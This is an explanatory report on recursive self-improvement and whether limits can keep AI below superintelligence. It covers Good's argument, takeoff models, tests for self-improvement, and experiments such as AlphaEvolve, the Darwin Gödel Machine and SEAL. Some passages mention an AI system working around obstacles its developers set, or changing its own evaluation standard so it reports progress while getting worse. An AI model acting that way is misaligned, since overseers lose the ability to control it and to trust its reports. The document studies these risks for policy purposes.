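# Can policy keep artificial intelligence below superintelligence? Learning, recursive self-improvement and the enforcement of limits

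## What do superintelligence, learning and self-improvement mean?

Superintelligence usually means a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1965) argued that such a machine would design better machines than people can, and that those machines would do the same. Researchers now call this process recursive self-improvement (RSI). An AI system improves itself or builds its successor, and the resulting system is better at making the next improvement. The rapid, accelerating rise in capability that might follow is called an intelligence explosion.

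For decades, superintelligence and self-improving AI were mainly subjects for philosophers and science fiction writers. They became an urgent policy issue in 2026, when AI companies reported that their models were doing a growing share of the work on new models. Anthropic estimated in September that its Claude models led 26% of the company's model research and development under human supervision, according to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026). Many proposals would let AI systems keep learning but prohibit superintelligence or unlimited self-improvement. Whether that aim is coherent depends first on what a model's learning consists of.

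### How a model learns

A large language model, the type of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings, called weights. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. Training adjusts the weights to make those probabilities useful.

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer runs the model over trillions of tokens of text and compares its predictions with the tokens that actually follow. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make those tokens more probable. The weights come to encode rules of grammar and facts about chemistry, without anyone entering them, because this improves the predictions. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes this as training a compressor, which amounts to training a predictor. A token takes one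 bit to store if the model gave it a probability of one half, and ten bits if the probability was one in 1,024. Pachocki, who is OpenAI's chief scientist, regards most other techniques in the field as ways of harnessing the intelligence that pretraining creates.

A freshly pretrained model continues text, so it may continue a question instead of answering it. Developers therefore add a second stage, reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Anthropic's chief science officer Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this stage teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

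When a computer can check a model's answers, the developer doesn't need a human to grade them. If a model writes 64 solutions to a mathematics problem and nine reach the right number, training reinforces the patterns of text in those nine. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credits this method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, with a number of recent gains in coding and mathematics. Salvaggio doubts that such gains carry over to everything a self-improving system would need, such as recognising that a line of research has failed and starting again.

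When training ends, the developer fixes the weights and runs copies of the model for users. A model in use can read a document, take a correction during a conversation, or write notes to a file and consult them the next day. Normally, none of this changes the weights. Salvaggio points out that a thousand agents working on one project are instances of the same training. Something learned in use reaches the weights only if the developer retrains the model or trains a successor on the results.

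Self-improvement currently happens mostly through a developer's next training run. The Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun told Fortune that a kind of self-improvement has gone on for years, since people use one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next.

### Compute, loss and algorithmic progress

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb estimates it as six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of text needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Ten thousand chips, each managing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would finish the training in about 17 days. Anthropic's chief architect Sam McCandlish wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year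 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, in many cases far less, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts text that the developer has kept out of training. For each token, the developer takes the probability p that the model gave to the token that came next and computes −ln p, then averages the results over all tokens. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would score about 0.69, and a model that was always certain of the right token would score zero.

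*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) summarises OpenAI's own figures, which are about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms averaged over tokens, the typical (geometric mean) probability assigned to the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. These steps look small for such a difference in ability because much of any text is easy to predict, and the remaining gains are in the hard parts, such as the one line of code that fixes a bug.

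Pretraining loss has also begun to fall faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data for METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

Loss figures are meaningful only relative to the text they were measured on. OpenAI used text from its own codebase, so its 0.8 may not be equivalent to another company's. Loss figures also leave out any capability added by reinforcement learning. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general capability scale.

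Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets a developer reach the same capability with less compute. It can come from better data selection, model design or training procedures. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, a model that takes 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP this year would take 3 × 10²⁵ next year and 10²⁵ the year after, on the same chips. This is the quantity to watch for self-improvement, because an AI system that finds a better training method can use it without waiting for a new chip factory. Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them.

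### Good's argument and what followed

Good had sketched the idea before 1965. Evolution spent only a small part of its time on the human form, so the main difficulty, Good (1962) suggested, might be to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. From there a baby, and even a baby Newton, would cost comparatively little more. People could then educate the machine, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. The 1965 version drops the lizard and is much tighter. Set out in steps, with the fourth left implicit in the original, it runs:

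1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on.
5. There would therefore be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

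The first ultraintelligent machine would thus be "the last invention that man need ever make". Many retellings omit Good's condition, quoted in Scribner's *What "RSI" means* (2026), that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". But Good did not advocate limits. The 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) divided the argument into premises so that a critic could see which one to deny. The equivalence premise is that there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human. The extension premise is that AI more intelligent than any human will follow soon after. The amplification premise is that this AI will then lead to superintelligence, which Chalmers defines as a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond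 a mouse. "Soon after" means within decades, although Chalmers thought years a reasonable guess for the last step. Good's own forecast of an ultraintelligent machine by 2000 was wrong.

The weak point in Good's version is the move from step 4 to step 5. Each machine can be better than the last while the total improvement stays limited. If the first machine gains ten points on some scale of intelligence, its successor five more, the next two and a half, and so on, every machine surpasses its designer, but the total gain never exceeds twenty points. An explosion requires gains that don't shrink like this, and Good gave no reason to expect them.

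Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, made this the central issue under the name "returns on cognitive reinvestment". Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who had earlier popularised the term RSI, borrowed a number from nuclear physics to explain it. In a pile of uranium, k is the average number of further neutrons that one neutron gives rise to through fission. Below one, the reaction dies away; above one, it grows. Yudkowsky described three corresponding outcomes for AI:

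- In a "fizzle", k is below one because each advance makes the next much harder to find. If work w yields an improvement of only log(w), reinvestment adds almost nothing: with w at 1,000 the first round gives 6.908, the second 6.915, and later rounds hardly move.
- In a "combustion", k is slightly above one. AI gradually takes over more of the world's research, and growth speeds up over a period in which people have some chance to react.
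- In an "explosion", k is far above one, and a system that can rewrite its own software or acquire more hardware improves vastly before anyone builds a new factory.

Yudkowsky based his case for an intelligence explosion largely on human evolution, which did not need exponentially more time for each large gain in intelligence. That is indirect evidence about software, and his paper presents the size of the returns as an open problem.

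Nick Bostrom, in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, wrote the same relation as a rate, dI/dt = O/R, where I is the system's intelligence, O is the effort going into improving it ("optimization power") and R is its resistance to improvement ("recalcitrance"). At first people supply most of O. Past a crossover point the system supplies most of it, so O rises with I. If O is proportional to I and R stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If R rises as fast as O, growth is linear. Bostrom expected R to fall, partly because a new human-level system could quickly make use of spare hardware and text it had not yet read, and judged a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one. One reader in *superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, an online discussion of the chapter, objected that developers would already have used up such easy gains on the way to human level. Later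 practice supports the objection for text, since models are already pretrained on enormous amounts of it before release.

### Three claims that often travel together

Discussions of superintelligence often fail to distinguish the claims that AI will pass human level, that it will improve itself, and that the improvement will accelerate. Any of them could be true without the others.

Human engineers might take AI past human level with more compute and better data, and a rule against self-improving systems would not stop them. Conversely, a model can help build its successor while still worse than people at much of the work, which is roughly what Thickstun describes. Sceptics in *RSI Is the New AGI*, a survey of reactions to Anthropic's figures, stress that writing code at an engineer's direction is far from running the whole research effort.

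Acceleration is also distinct from self-improvement. Self-improvement can slow down, as it does in Yudkowsky's fizzle, and progress can speed up for reasons that have little to do with AI doing research. OpenAI's steeper loss curve since February 2026 is good evidence of faster progress on that measure, but the curve alone doesn't show how much of the change came from AI systems' work, larger training runs or human ideas.

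The philosophical paper *Against the singularity hypothesis* defines a singularity hypothesis as the claim that a specified quantity will grow at an accelerating rate and that this growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history. Someone can accept the accelerating growth without expecting a discontinuity. Specifying the quantity is also difficult for lawmakers, because a regulator has to identify a single measure of intelligence, while Chalmers could assume for the sake of argument that one exists.

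### A line, and someone to hold it

The central questions of this report are whether a line can be defined between learning and runaway self-improvement, and whether institutions could enforce it.

A model that summarises a document is not improving itself, while a system that designs, trains and releases its own successors with no person involved plainly is. AI companies disagree about the cases in between, such as a model that writes training code, grades another model's answers or chooses the next experiment. Fortune reports that some companies count any feedback from AI into model improvement as recursive self-improvement (RSI), while others reserve the term for a fully autonomous process. By the wide definition, the industry began RSI years ago. Scribner, who defines RSI as building better versions without human guidance, concluded in September 2026 that it had not yet arrived. Kaplan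 writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", which would permit a great deal of automated research as long as people supervised it.

Chalmers claims only that superintelligence will come "absent defeaters", which could include disasters, disinclination and active prevention. A policy to keep AI below superintelligence is an attempt at active prevention. Yudkowsky's example of the uranium pile gives some idea of what prevention requires. In Chicago in 1942, Enrico Fermi drew out a neutron-absorbing rod six inches at a time, watched the neutron count level off after each step, and predicted the step after which it would keep rising. When he reached that step, the neutron multiplication factor k was 1.0006 and the count doubled every two minutes, slowly enough for Fermi to shut the reaction down after 28 minutes.

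Fermi understood the physics, had instruments that measured the right thing and controlled the only pile. AI developers have no agreed measurement of k, and several companies and states are building at once. Yudkowsky adds that a capable AI system pursuing a goal may look for ways around an obstacle, whereas uranium does not push the rod back out. Pachocki's proposal of November 2026 is a first attempt at a shared measurement. As Kaplan describes it, each company would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. Each company would still enforce the limits on itself.

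## Where does learning end and self-improvement begin?

A limit on loss applies to any model, however its developer made it. A rule against recursive self-improvement (RSI) also needs a way to tell which changes inside an AI system count as the system improving itself. The competing definitions of RSI don't settle this. Besides the wide meaning and the fully autonomous one, METR (2026) lists a third, which requires feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. METR's researchers found the term confusing enough that they decided not to use it in a technical sense.

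At least four tests could mark the line:

- The procedure test asks what changes. In ordinary learning the weights change, while the training procedure (the code and settings that turn data into new weights) stays as the developer wrote it. A system passes this test if it can change the procedure too.
- The approval test asks who chooses a change and who can refuse it. A system passes if no person does either.
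- The recursion test asks whether the improved system makes the next improvement.
- The acceleration test asks whether each round of improvement makes the next round faster or larger.

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models*, a theoretical paper from July 2026, traces something close to the recursion test to Yudkowsky's early writing. In the paper's terms, RSI expands a system's capacity to improve, whereas ordinary optimisation only makes it better at its tasks. The approval test has more than two possible results. Chen, Wang and Qu's survey of 1,250 papers, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), distinguishes three kinds of loop: those in which a person reviews every change, those in which software scores the changes but people audit the results and control release, and closed loops with no human review. Almost all the published work they found belongs to the second group, although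 they warn that companies may not publish their most advanced work.

The tests can give different results even for ordinary software. Many training programs automatically reduce the size of their weight adjustments when the loss stops falling. This changes a setting of the training procedure without anyone's approval, yet nobody regards it as the start of an intelligence explosion. By contrast, when a chess program learns by playing against itself, each stronger version serves as the opponent for the next, but the learning rule never changes.

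### A program that must prove its rewrites

The formal ideal of self-improvement is the Gödel machine, named after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose 1931 work showed how a formal system can make statements about itself. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that can rewrite any part of its own code as soon as it has proved that the rewrite is useful. It works as follows:

1. The programmer loads the machine with a problem-solving routine, which may be mediocre, and a proof searcher.
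2. The programmer also supplies axioms. They describe the hardware, the starting software itself, whatever is known about the environment, and a utility function, such as the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life.
3. The proof searcher works through pairs, each consisting of a candidate rewrite and a possible proof. It looks for a proof of one particular theorem, that making this rewrite now gives higher utility than leaving the code as it is.
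4. When it finds such a proof, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher.

The comparison in step 3 is strict because a machine that leaves its code alone can go on searching for better rewrites. Suppose a machine has 1,000 hours left and earns one unit of reward an hour. One candidate rewrite would raise this to 1.2 units but delete the proof searcher, for a total of 1,200. If the unmodified machine would find a better rewrite after 50 hours, yielding 1.5 units an hour, then leaving the code alone for now yields 50 + 950 × 1.5 = 1,475. The claim that the machine should make the first rewrite is therefore false, and a machine with true axioms cannot prove it. This is why Schmidhuber could show that any rewrite the machine does make is globally optimal, relative to its axioms and resources, and not just an improvement on its current code.

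A Gödel machine passes the procedure, approval and recursion tests about as completely as any system could, yet it may never improve. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove, so the machine has to ignore some rewrites that would help. Schmidhuber notes that in certain contrived environments, and with certain utility functions, it would never prove the theorem it needs before it can rewrite itself, and that a real machine also has to find its proofs within limited time and memory. He answers that people can't do much with an unprovable improvement either. This is unconvincing as a description of engineering, since engineers routinely adopt unproved changes after testing them.

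The proof requirement has also kept the idea theoretical. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a feasible implementation was out of reach until language models could act as capable coding agents. The self-improving systems of 2025 replaced proof with experiment. They make a change, measure the result and keep what works.

### Improving the code that trains the next model

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a coding agent of the same name that searches for better algorithms. The user gives it a problem description and a starting program, which *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes as typically naive and unoptimised. The user normally also writes the evaluator, code that runs a candidate program and returns a score. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the evaluator to fitness in natural selection.

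The search then runs in a loop. AlphaEvolve puts some of the better programs from its database into a prompt, and two of Google's language models write altered versions. The fast Gemini Flash supplies many ideas, while the stronger Gemini Pro supplies fewer, deeper ones. The evaluator runs and scores the new programs, the database stores them, and an evolutionary algorithm selects which ones go into later prompts.

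A later use of AlphaEvolve shows how much depends on the scoring. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026), researchers sought a better upper bound on the matrix multiplication exponent, which describes how fast the work of multiplying two matrices grows with their size. AlphaEvolve rewrote an optimisation program, and each version ran for about five hours on a single chip and produced a bound. A separate program then recomputed the result in exact fractions, so that a rounding error could not be mistaken for a better bound.

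Several of AlphaEvolve's results were used to build AI. It found a way to divide up a large matrix multiplication that made one piece of Gemini's training code 23% faster and cut total training time by 1%, which implies that this code took up only about a twentieth of the training time. It also sped up FlashAttention, a widely used routine for language models, by up to 32.5%. A scheduling rule it discovered recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. By May 2026, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the company was regularly using AlphaEvolve to design its next generation of AI chips.

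So AlphaEvolve, which runs on Gemini, improved the procedure that trains Gemini. In each case it could change only the program it was given, while the evaluator, the Gemini weights and the evolutionary search stayed fixed. The loop closed only when Google's engineers adopted the new code, trained another Gemini model and put that model into AlphaEvolve. People also guided much of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes how experts spent many months discovering which constraints and scores would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

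The result is weak evidence of acceleration. A faster matrix multiplication gives the same answer sooner, so it makes the next Gemini better at writing fast code only if Google spends the saved computing time on improving it. The saving is also small. If each generation of Gemini cut training time by another 1%, halving it would take 69 generations.

### An agent that edits its own code

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the self-rewriting of Schmidhuber's design but drops the requirement for a proof. The system improves a coding agent, which consists of a language model and a harness, the surrounding software that lets the model read files, run commands and edit programs. Because the harness is itself a program, the agent can edit it.

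The experiment began with one simple agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Each of the 80 rounds went like this:

1. The system picked a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far. It favoured agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent kept some chance of selection.
2. The parent examined the logs of its own test results and proposed a new feature for itself.
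3. The parent wrote that feature into a copy of its own code, which became a new agent.
4. The system tested the new agent, first on ten programming tasks and then, if it did well enough, on larger sets. It discarded any agent that no longer ran or could no longer edit code.

The main benchmark was SWE-bench, a collection of repair tasks from real software projects. The best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the best agent's score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The useful changes were the kind a good software engineer might suggest. The agents learned to view a few lines of a file instead of the whole file, to make several attempts at a task, and to have a second model pick the best attempt.

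Part of the gain probably reflects selection for the test tasks. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, about seven points more than on the full benchmark, whereas the starting agent scored about the same on both. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026), an audit of claims of recursive self-improvement, checks for this overlap between the tasks used to select changes and the tasks used to report the result. But some of the improvement carried over to a different benchmark. When Zhang and colleagues tested the agent that had evolved on SWE-bench on Polyglot, it scored 28.9%, double the starting agent's score. Transfer from Polyglot to SWE-bench was much weaker, with the evolved agent scoring 24.5% against the starting agent's 20.0%.

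In a comparison run that bears directly on the recursion test, Zhang and colleagues had the original agent make all the modifications, so improved agents never got to improve anything. Scores rose early and then quickly tapered off, so letting improved agents do the work made a measurable difference. Another run kept no archive and always modified the latest version of the system. It also did worse, because one bad change made every later improvement harder. In the original experiment, the best agent's ancestors included two that scored lower than their parents.

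However, the agents could not change the language model's weights, the rule for choosing parents, the archive or the benchmarks. When the researchers replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent's score on SWE-bench rose to 59.5% with no further evolution. That gain came from Anthropic's training, which the agents could not affect. The experiment also did not show acceleration. A run took about two weeks, the best agent still fell short of the leading commercial ones, and Zhang and colleagues left open whether a longer run would keep yielding gains.

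Later systems have loosened some of these restrictions. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a task. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* explains that in Hyperagents, even the procedure for making modifications can be modified.

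### A model that writes its own training data

The Darwin Gödel Machine left its model's weights unchanged, but SEAL (short for self-adapting language models) updates them. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write "self-edits", the material used to update its own weights. In their main experiment, the model (Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 7 billion weights) read a short passage and wrote a list of its implications. A standard algorithm then trained a copy of the model on the list, and the copy answered questions about the passage without seeing it.

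The researchers also used the answers to teach the model to write better self-edits. For each of 50 passages, the model wrote five candidate lists, and the researchers trained a separate copy on each list and tested it. They then trained the original model on the lists that produced the best copies, and repeated the process. SEAL thus has an inner loop, which puts the content of a passage into the weights, and an outer loop, which improves the model's skill at writing self-edits.

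Without the passage in view, the original model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Training on the passage itself raised this to only 33.5%. Training on the model's own lists raised it to 39.7%, and to 47.0% after two rounds of the outer loop. Lists written by GPT-4.1, a much larger OpenAI model, gave 46.3%. When the researchers trained on 200 passages together, SEAL reached 43.8%, compared with 39.4% for GPT-4.1's lists.

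In the second experiment, a model with only 1 billion weights chose the settings for its own training on visual puzzles, including how fast to learn and which rotated or reflected copies of the examples to practise on. Its success rate rose from 20% before the outer loop to 72.5% after it. The test covered only eight puzzles, with five attempts each, and the researchers had picked puzzles they knew this model could solve with the right settings. The best human-designed settings scored 100%.

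SEAL passes the recursion test on a small scale, because the model from round one wrote the self-edits for round two. It clearly fails the acceleration test. Returns diminished after two rounds, and Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model had quickly settled on a style of note that is easy to learn from. SEAL doesn't really pass the procedure test either, because its self-edits contain only training data and settings, which a fixed algorithm then applies. In principle, a self-edit could be any program, as *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) observes.

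Two other problems hindered open-ended learning. Each self-edit took 30 to 45 seconds to test because the researchers had to train and evaluate a model, so the 250 self-edits in a round would take two to three hours if tested one after another. The model's performance on earlier passages also gradually declined as it learned new ones, a long-standing problem called catastrophic forgetting.

### Five cases, four tests

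The table applies the tests to five kinds of change that a rule would have to classify. The entries describe typical arrangements, most of which a developer could set up differently.

| Case | What changes? | Who chooses and approves the change? | Does the improved system make the next improvement? | Does each round speed up the next? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model learning within a conversation | The text it works from; the weights stay the same | The user, through what they type | No; the gain usually ends with the conversation | No |
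| Continual learning after release | Weights or stored notes, under a fixed procedure | Software selects the lessons; people usually control release | Partly; its work supplies new experience, but it doesn't design the updates | Not usually |
| Self-play | Weights, under a fixed learning rule | The rules of the game or an automatic checker, both set by people | Yes for the practice material, no for the method | Not for long; gains level off as play improves |
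| An AI tuning a training script | Part of the training procedure | The AI proposes, a score selects, engineers usually decide | Only if the model trained with the new script does the next tuning | Slightly, if the savings go into further tuning |
| An AI designing its successor | Potentially everything, including data, model design, training code and tests | Anyone from a large research staff to nobody | Yes, if the successor takes over the work | Unknown; it depends on the returns to research |

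The important difference between kinds of learning in use is how long a change lasts. Chen and colleagues point out that a revised answer disappears when the task ends, some systems adjust their weights for a single session, and changes to an agent's harness can accumulate indefinitely. A model that keeps notes can therefore move from the first row of the table to the second without any change to its weights.

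A limited form of continual learning after release is already in commercial use. *CARE* (2026) describes a customer-service agent that reviews its past work, traces the causes of errors and retrains its model automatically. The new version reaches customers only after it passes an evaluation and deployment checks. *CARE* calls this bounded recursive self-improvement (RSI). If a law against RSI used the term as engineers do, it could cover a company that sells customer-service software.

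Self-play has produced superhuman players of chess and Go, as Zhang and colleagues note, under learning rules that the players could not change. A ban on systems that modify their own training procedure would not have stopped any of them. These successes show that keeping the training procedure fixed does not cap a system's ability at a task. They don't prove that self-play would carry a general system past human level, because chess and Go are narrow domains in which results can be scored perfectly.

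The row on training scripts covers the widest range of cases. It includes the software developers have long used to search for good training settings, as well as AlphaEvolve's faster matrix multiplication. It would also include an AI system that invented a much better way to train language models. These examples differ in the size of their effect, which nobody knows until someone has run the new script.

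AI systems also do part of the work of designing their successors. Scribner (2026) reports in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* that an OpenAI employee described the training of new experimental models as largely automated, with AI systems running experiments that people direct. This arrangement meets much of the recursion test, although people still choose what to try.

### Who or what is the "self"?

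Salvaggio asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement refers to, and where the boundary of the system lies. Self-improvement needs a signal that separates better from worse, and Salvaggio argues that a model can't yet produce signals of the same quality for every layer of its own construction. Without an outside source, the loop would add distortion with each pass, like a microphone in front of its own loudspeaker. If Salvaggio is right, it is a company that improves itself, together with its staff, its computers and the tests that people have written, rather than the model.

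AlphaEvolve fits this description well, since Google's engineers chose the problems, checked the new chip circuit and trained the next Gemini. Chen and colleagues, whose survey Salvaggio draws on, also support the description with evidence that language models largely fail to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. New systems increasingly rely on a program that runs the code or a tool that checks the facts, and self-improvement has been strongest where such checks are strictest.

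However, locating the "self" elsewhere does not break the loop. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that recursive improvement can run through a whole research arrangement of AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computing equipment. One AI rewriting its own code is only a special case. The definition requires only that the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. A company meets that requirement if its AI makes its researchers faster and those researchers then build better AI.

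The objection makes the already wide definition of RSI look even wider. If the "self" is the company, then engineers who design computer chips on computers have been practicing RSI for decades, and the term no longer identifies what people are worried about. The difference is that more of the work now passes through the AI.

That share can in principle be tested by holding one part of the loop fixed and observing the rest. Zhang and colleagues did this by making the original agent do all the modifying, and progress tapered off. A company could do the same by giving some research teams last year's model and comparing their progress with that of its other teams. Another test would be to remove the people. Salvaggio describes a study from the summer of 2026 that came close to this. Researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference,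 and human researchers graded the agents' attempts. The agents managed the engineering, but they did not take in feedback or abandon approaches that had plainly failed.

On that evidence, people were still a necessary part of the "self" in mid-2026, and Salvaggio's description was accurate at the time. But the finding is about particular models, and a better model could overturn it without any change in how the company is organised. The objection is in one respect good news for a regulator, because a court can give orders to a company, and a loop that runs through employees has points where somebody has to sign off.

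### A difference of kind or of degree?

The *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, defines RSI by combining the procedure and recursion tests. The AI system must improve its own architecture, training process or code in ways that make it "meaningfully more capable", and then use the improved version to make further improvements. On this definition, AI that writes code for a training pipeline is part of routine development so long as the resulting model doesn't go on to improve the pipeline again. Krystal Jackson, who directs the institute's research on AI security, asks in the blog post *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* how to tell routine development from true RSI and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. The configuration matters because the same model can be a coding assistant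 in one set-up and part of a self-improving loop in another.

The institute expects RSI to arrive through many compounding improvements in models, their tools and the software that connects agents, rather than at a single moment. It also acknowledges that there is no consensus on which signals should trigger closer monitoring or a pause. Whether a system counts as RSI therefore depends heavily on how "meaningfully" is interpreted. By most standards, the Darwin Gödel Machine's rise from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench is meaningful, which would make the system a case of RSI.

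Other bodies use the approval test and would reach a different conclusion. The British government's AI Security Institute calls the growing delegation of research to AI "AI R&D automation", and its *Technical primer* defines RSI as full automation, with no human intervention. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* associates full RSI with systems that can fully build their own successors. By these definitions, neither the Darwin Gödel Machine nor Google's use of AlphaEvolve qualifies, since people trained the underlying models and set the goals.

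Chen and colleagues offer the best candidate for a difference in kind. In their account, bounded self-refinement improves a system against a fixed external standard, while open-ended recursive self-improvement also lets the system change that standard or the machinery that applies it. AlphaEvolve, the Darwin Gödel Machine and SEAL were all bounded in this sense, because none could alter the score it was trying to raise. The distinction also matters for safety, because a system that changes its own standard could report steady progress while getting worse at what its developers care about.

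But developers can cross even this line in small steps. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that SEAL could write its own exam questions, so that it could learn from texts that come without them. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting the test tasks evolve along with the agents, and letting an agent rewrite the script that trains its language model. Each change would modestly extend a published experiment and give the system control of part of the standard or the procedure, while people keep the rest.

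The difference between learning and self-improvement is therefore mainly one of degree. Approval and acceleration both come in degrees. The procedure and recursion tests give clearer answers for a small program than for a loop that runs through a company. Even when their answers are clear, these two tests are a poor guide to danger. A rule based on them would cover the Darwin Gödel Machine, a two-week experiment that trailed the best commercial agents, but not a far more capable model that people had trained by ordinary methods. The acceleration test comes closest to what people fear about an intelligence explosion, and it is the only test that none of the three systems passed.

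## When does self-improvement accelerate, and when does it slow down?

A quantity grows exponentially if it always takes the same time to double. Growth is faster than exponential if the doubling time shrinks, and slower if it lengthens. In a software intelligence explosion, progress would be faster than exponential even with the same staff and the same chips, so it is misleading to call it "exponential self-improvement", as people who fear it often do. Exponential progress also doesn't require AI to improve itself. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that AI software has recently become about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while research staff at leading companies grew about 2.4-fold a year. Human researchers can sustain this exponential progress as long as their employers can keep more than doubling the staff every year.

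### Three kinds of growth

Let A be the level of AI software, measured so that doubling A doubles the research an AI system can do on the same chips. Suppose that AI now does all the research. A simple model of the feedback loop is

dA/dt = A^(1+e)

where dA/dt is the speed at which the software improves and e describes the strength of the loop. If e is zero, software that is twice as good improves twice as fast, so its percentage growth stays constant. If e is above zero, doubling A more than doubles the speed, and if e is below zero, doubling A less than doubles it.

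Inverting the equation gives the time each small step dA takes, which is dA/A^(1+e). Adding up these times from A = 1 gives the total time needed to reach any level A, which is (1 − A^(−e))/e, or ln A when e is zero.

- With e above zero, the term A^(−e) shrinks towards nothing as A rises, so the total time can never exceed 1/e. The model reaches infinity at that moment, which for e = 0.5 is t = 2. Mathematicians call this a singularity.
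- With e at zero, every doubling takes ln 2, or about 0.69. This is exponential growth.
- With e below zero, each doubling takes longer than the last. For e = −0.5 the solution is A = (1 + t/2)², so the software improves roughly with the square of time.

| | From 1 to 2 | From 2 to 4 | From 4 to 8 | Total time to reach 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e = 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 1.8 |
| e = 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 4.6 |
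| e = −0.5 | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.66 | 18 |

The last column matters for any policy that aims to keep AI below a fixed level, because in this model even slowing growth eventually passes every level. It takes ten times as long as accelerating growth to reach 100.

### Returns to research

The value of e depends on the returns to research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use a standard model from the economics of innovation:

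dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here E is the amount of research labour, β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and λ measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. When AI does all the research, better software provides more research labour on the same chips, so E rises in proportion to A. Substituting A for E and dropping constants gives dA/dt = A^(1+λ−β), so e is λ − β.

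Most studies report the ratio r = λ/β, which is above one exactly when e is above zero. Each time the total research effort so far doubles, the software doubles r times. Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli's two figures, expressed as logarithms, are 0.92 and 0.86 a year, so r is about 1.07.

Others have applied similar methods to different fields. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates r for language models, computer vision and reinforcement learning. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (Davidson and Houlden) also starts from computer vision. Tadepalli cites a 2024 estimate by Ege Erdil and colleagues for chess programs.

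| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | Language models, mainly the cost of running them | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
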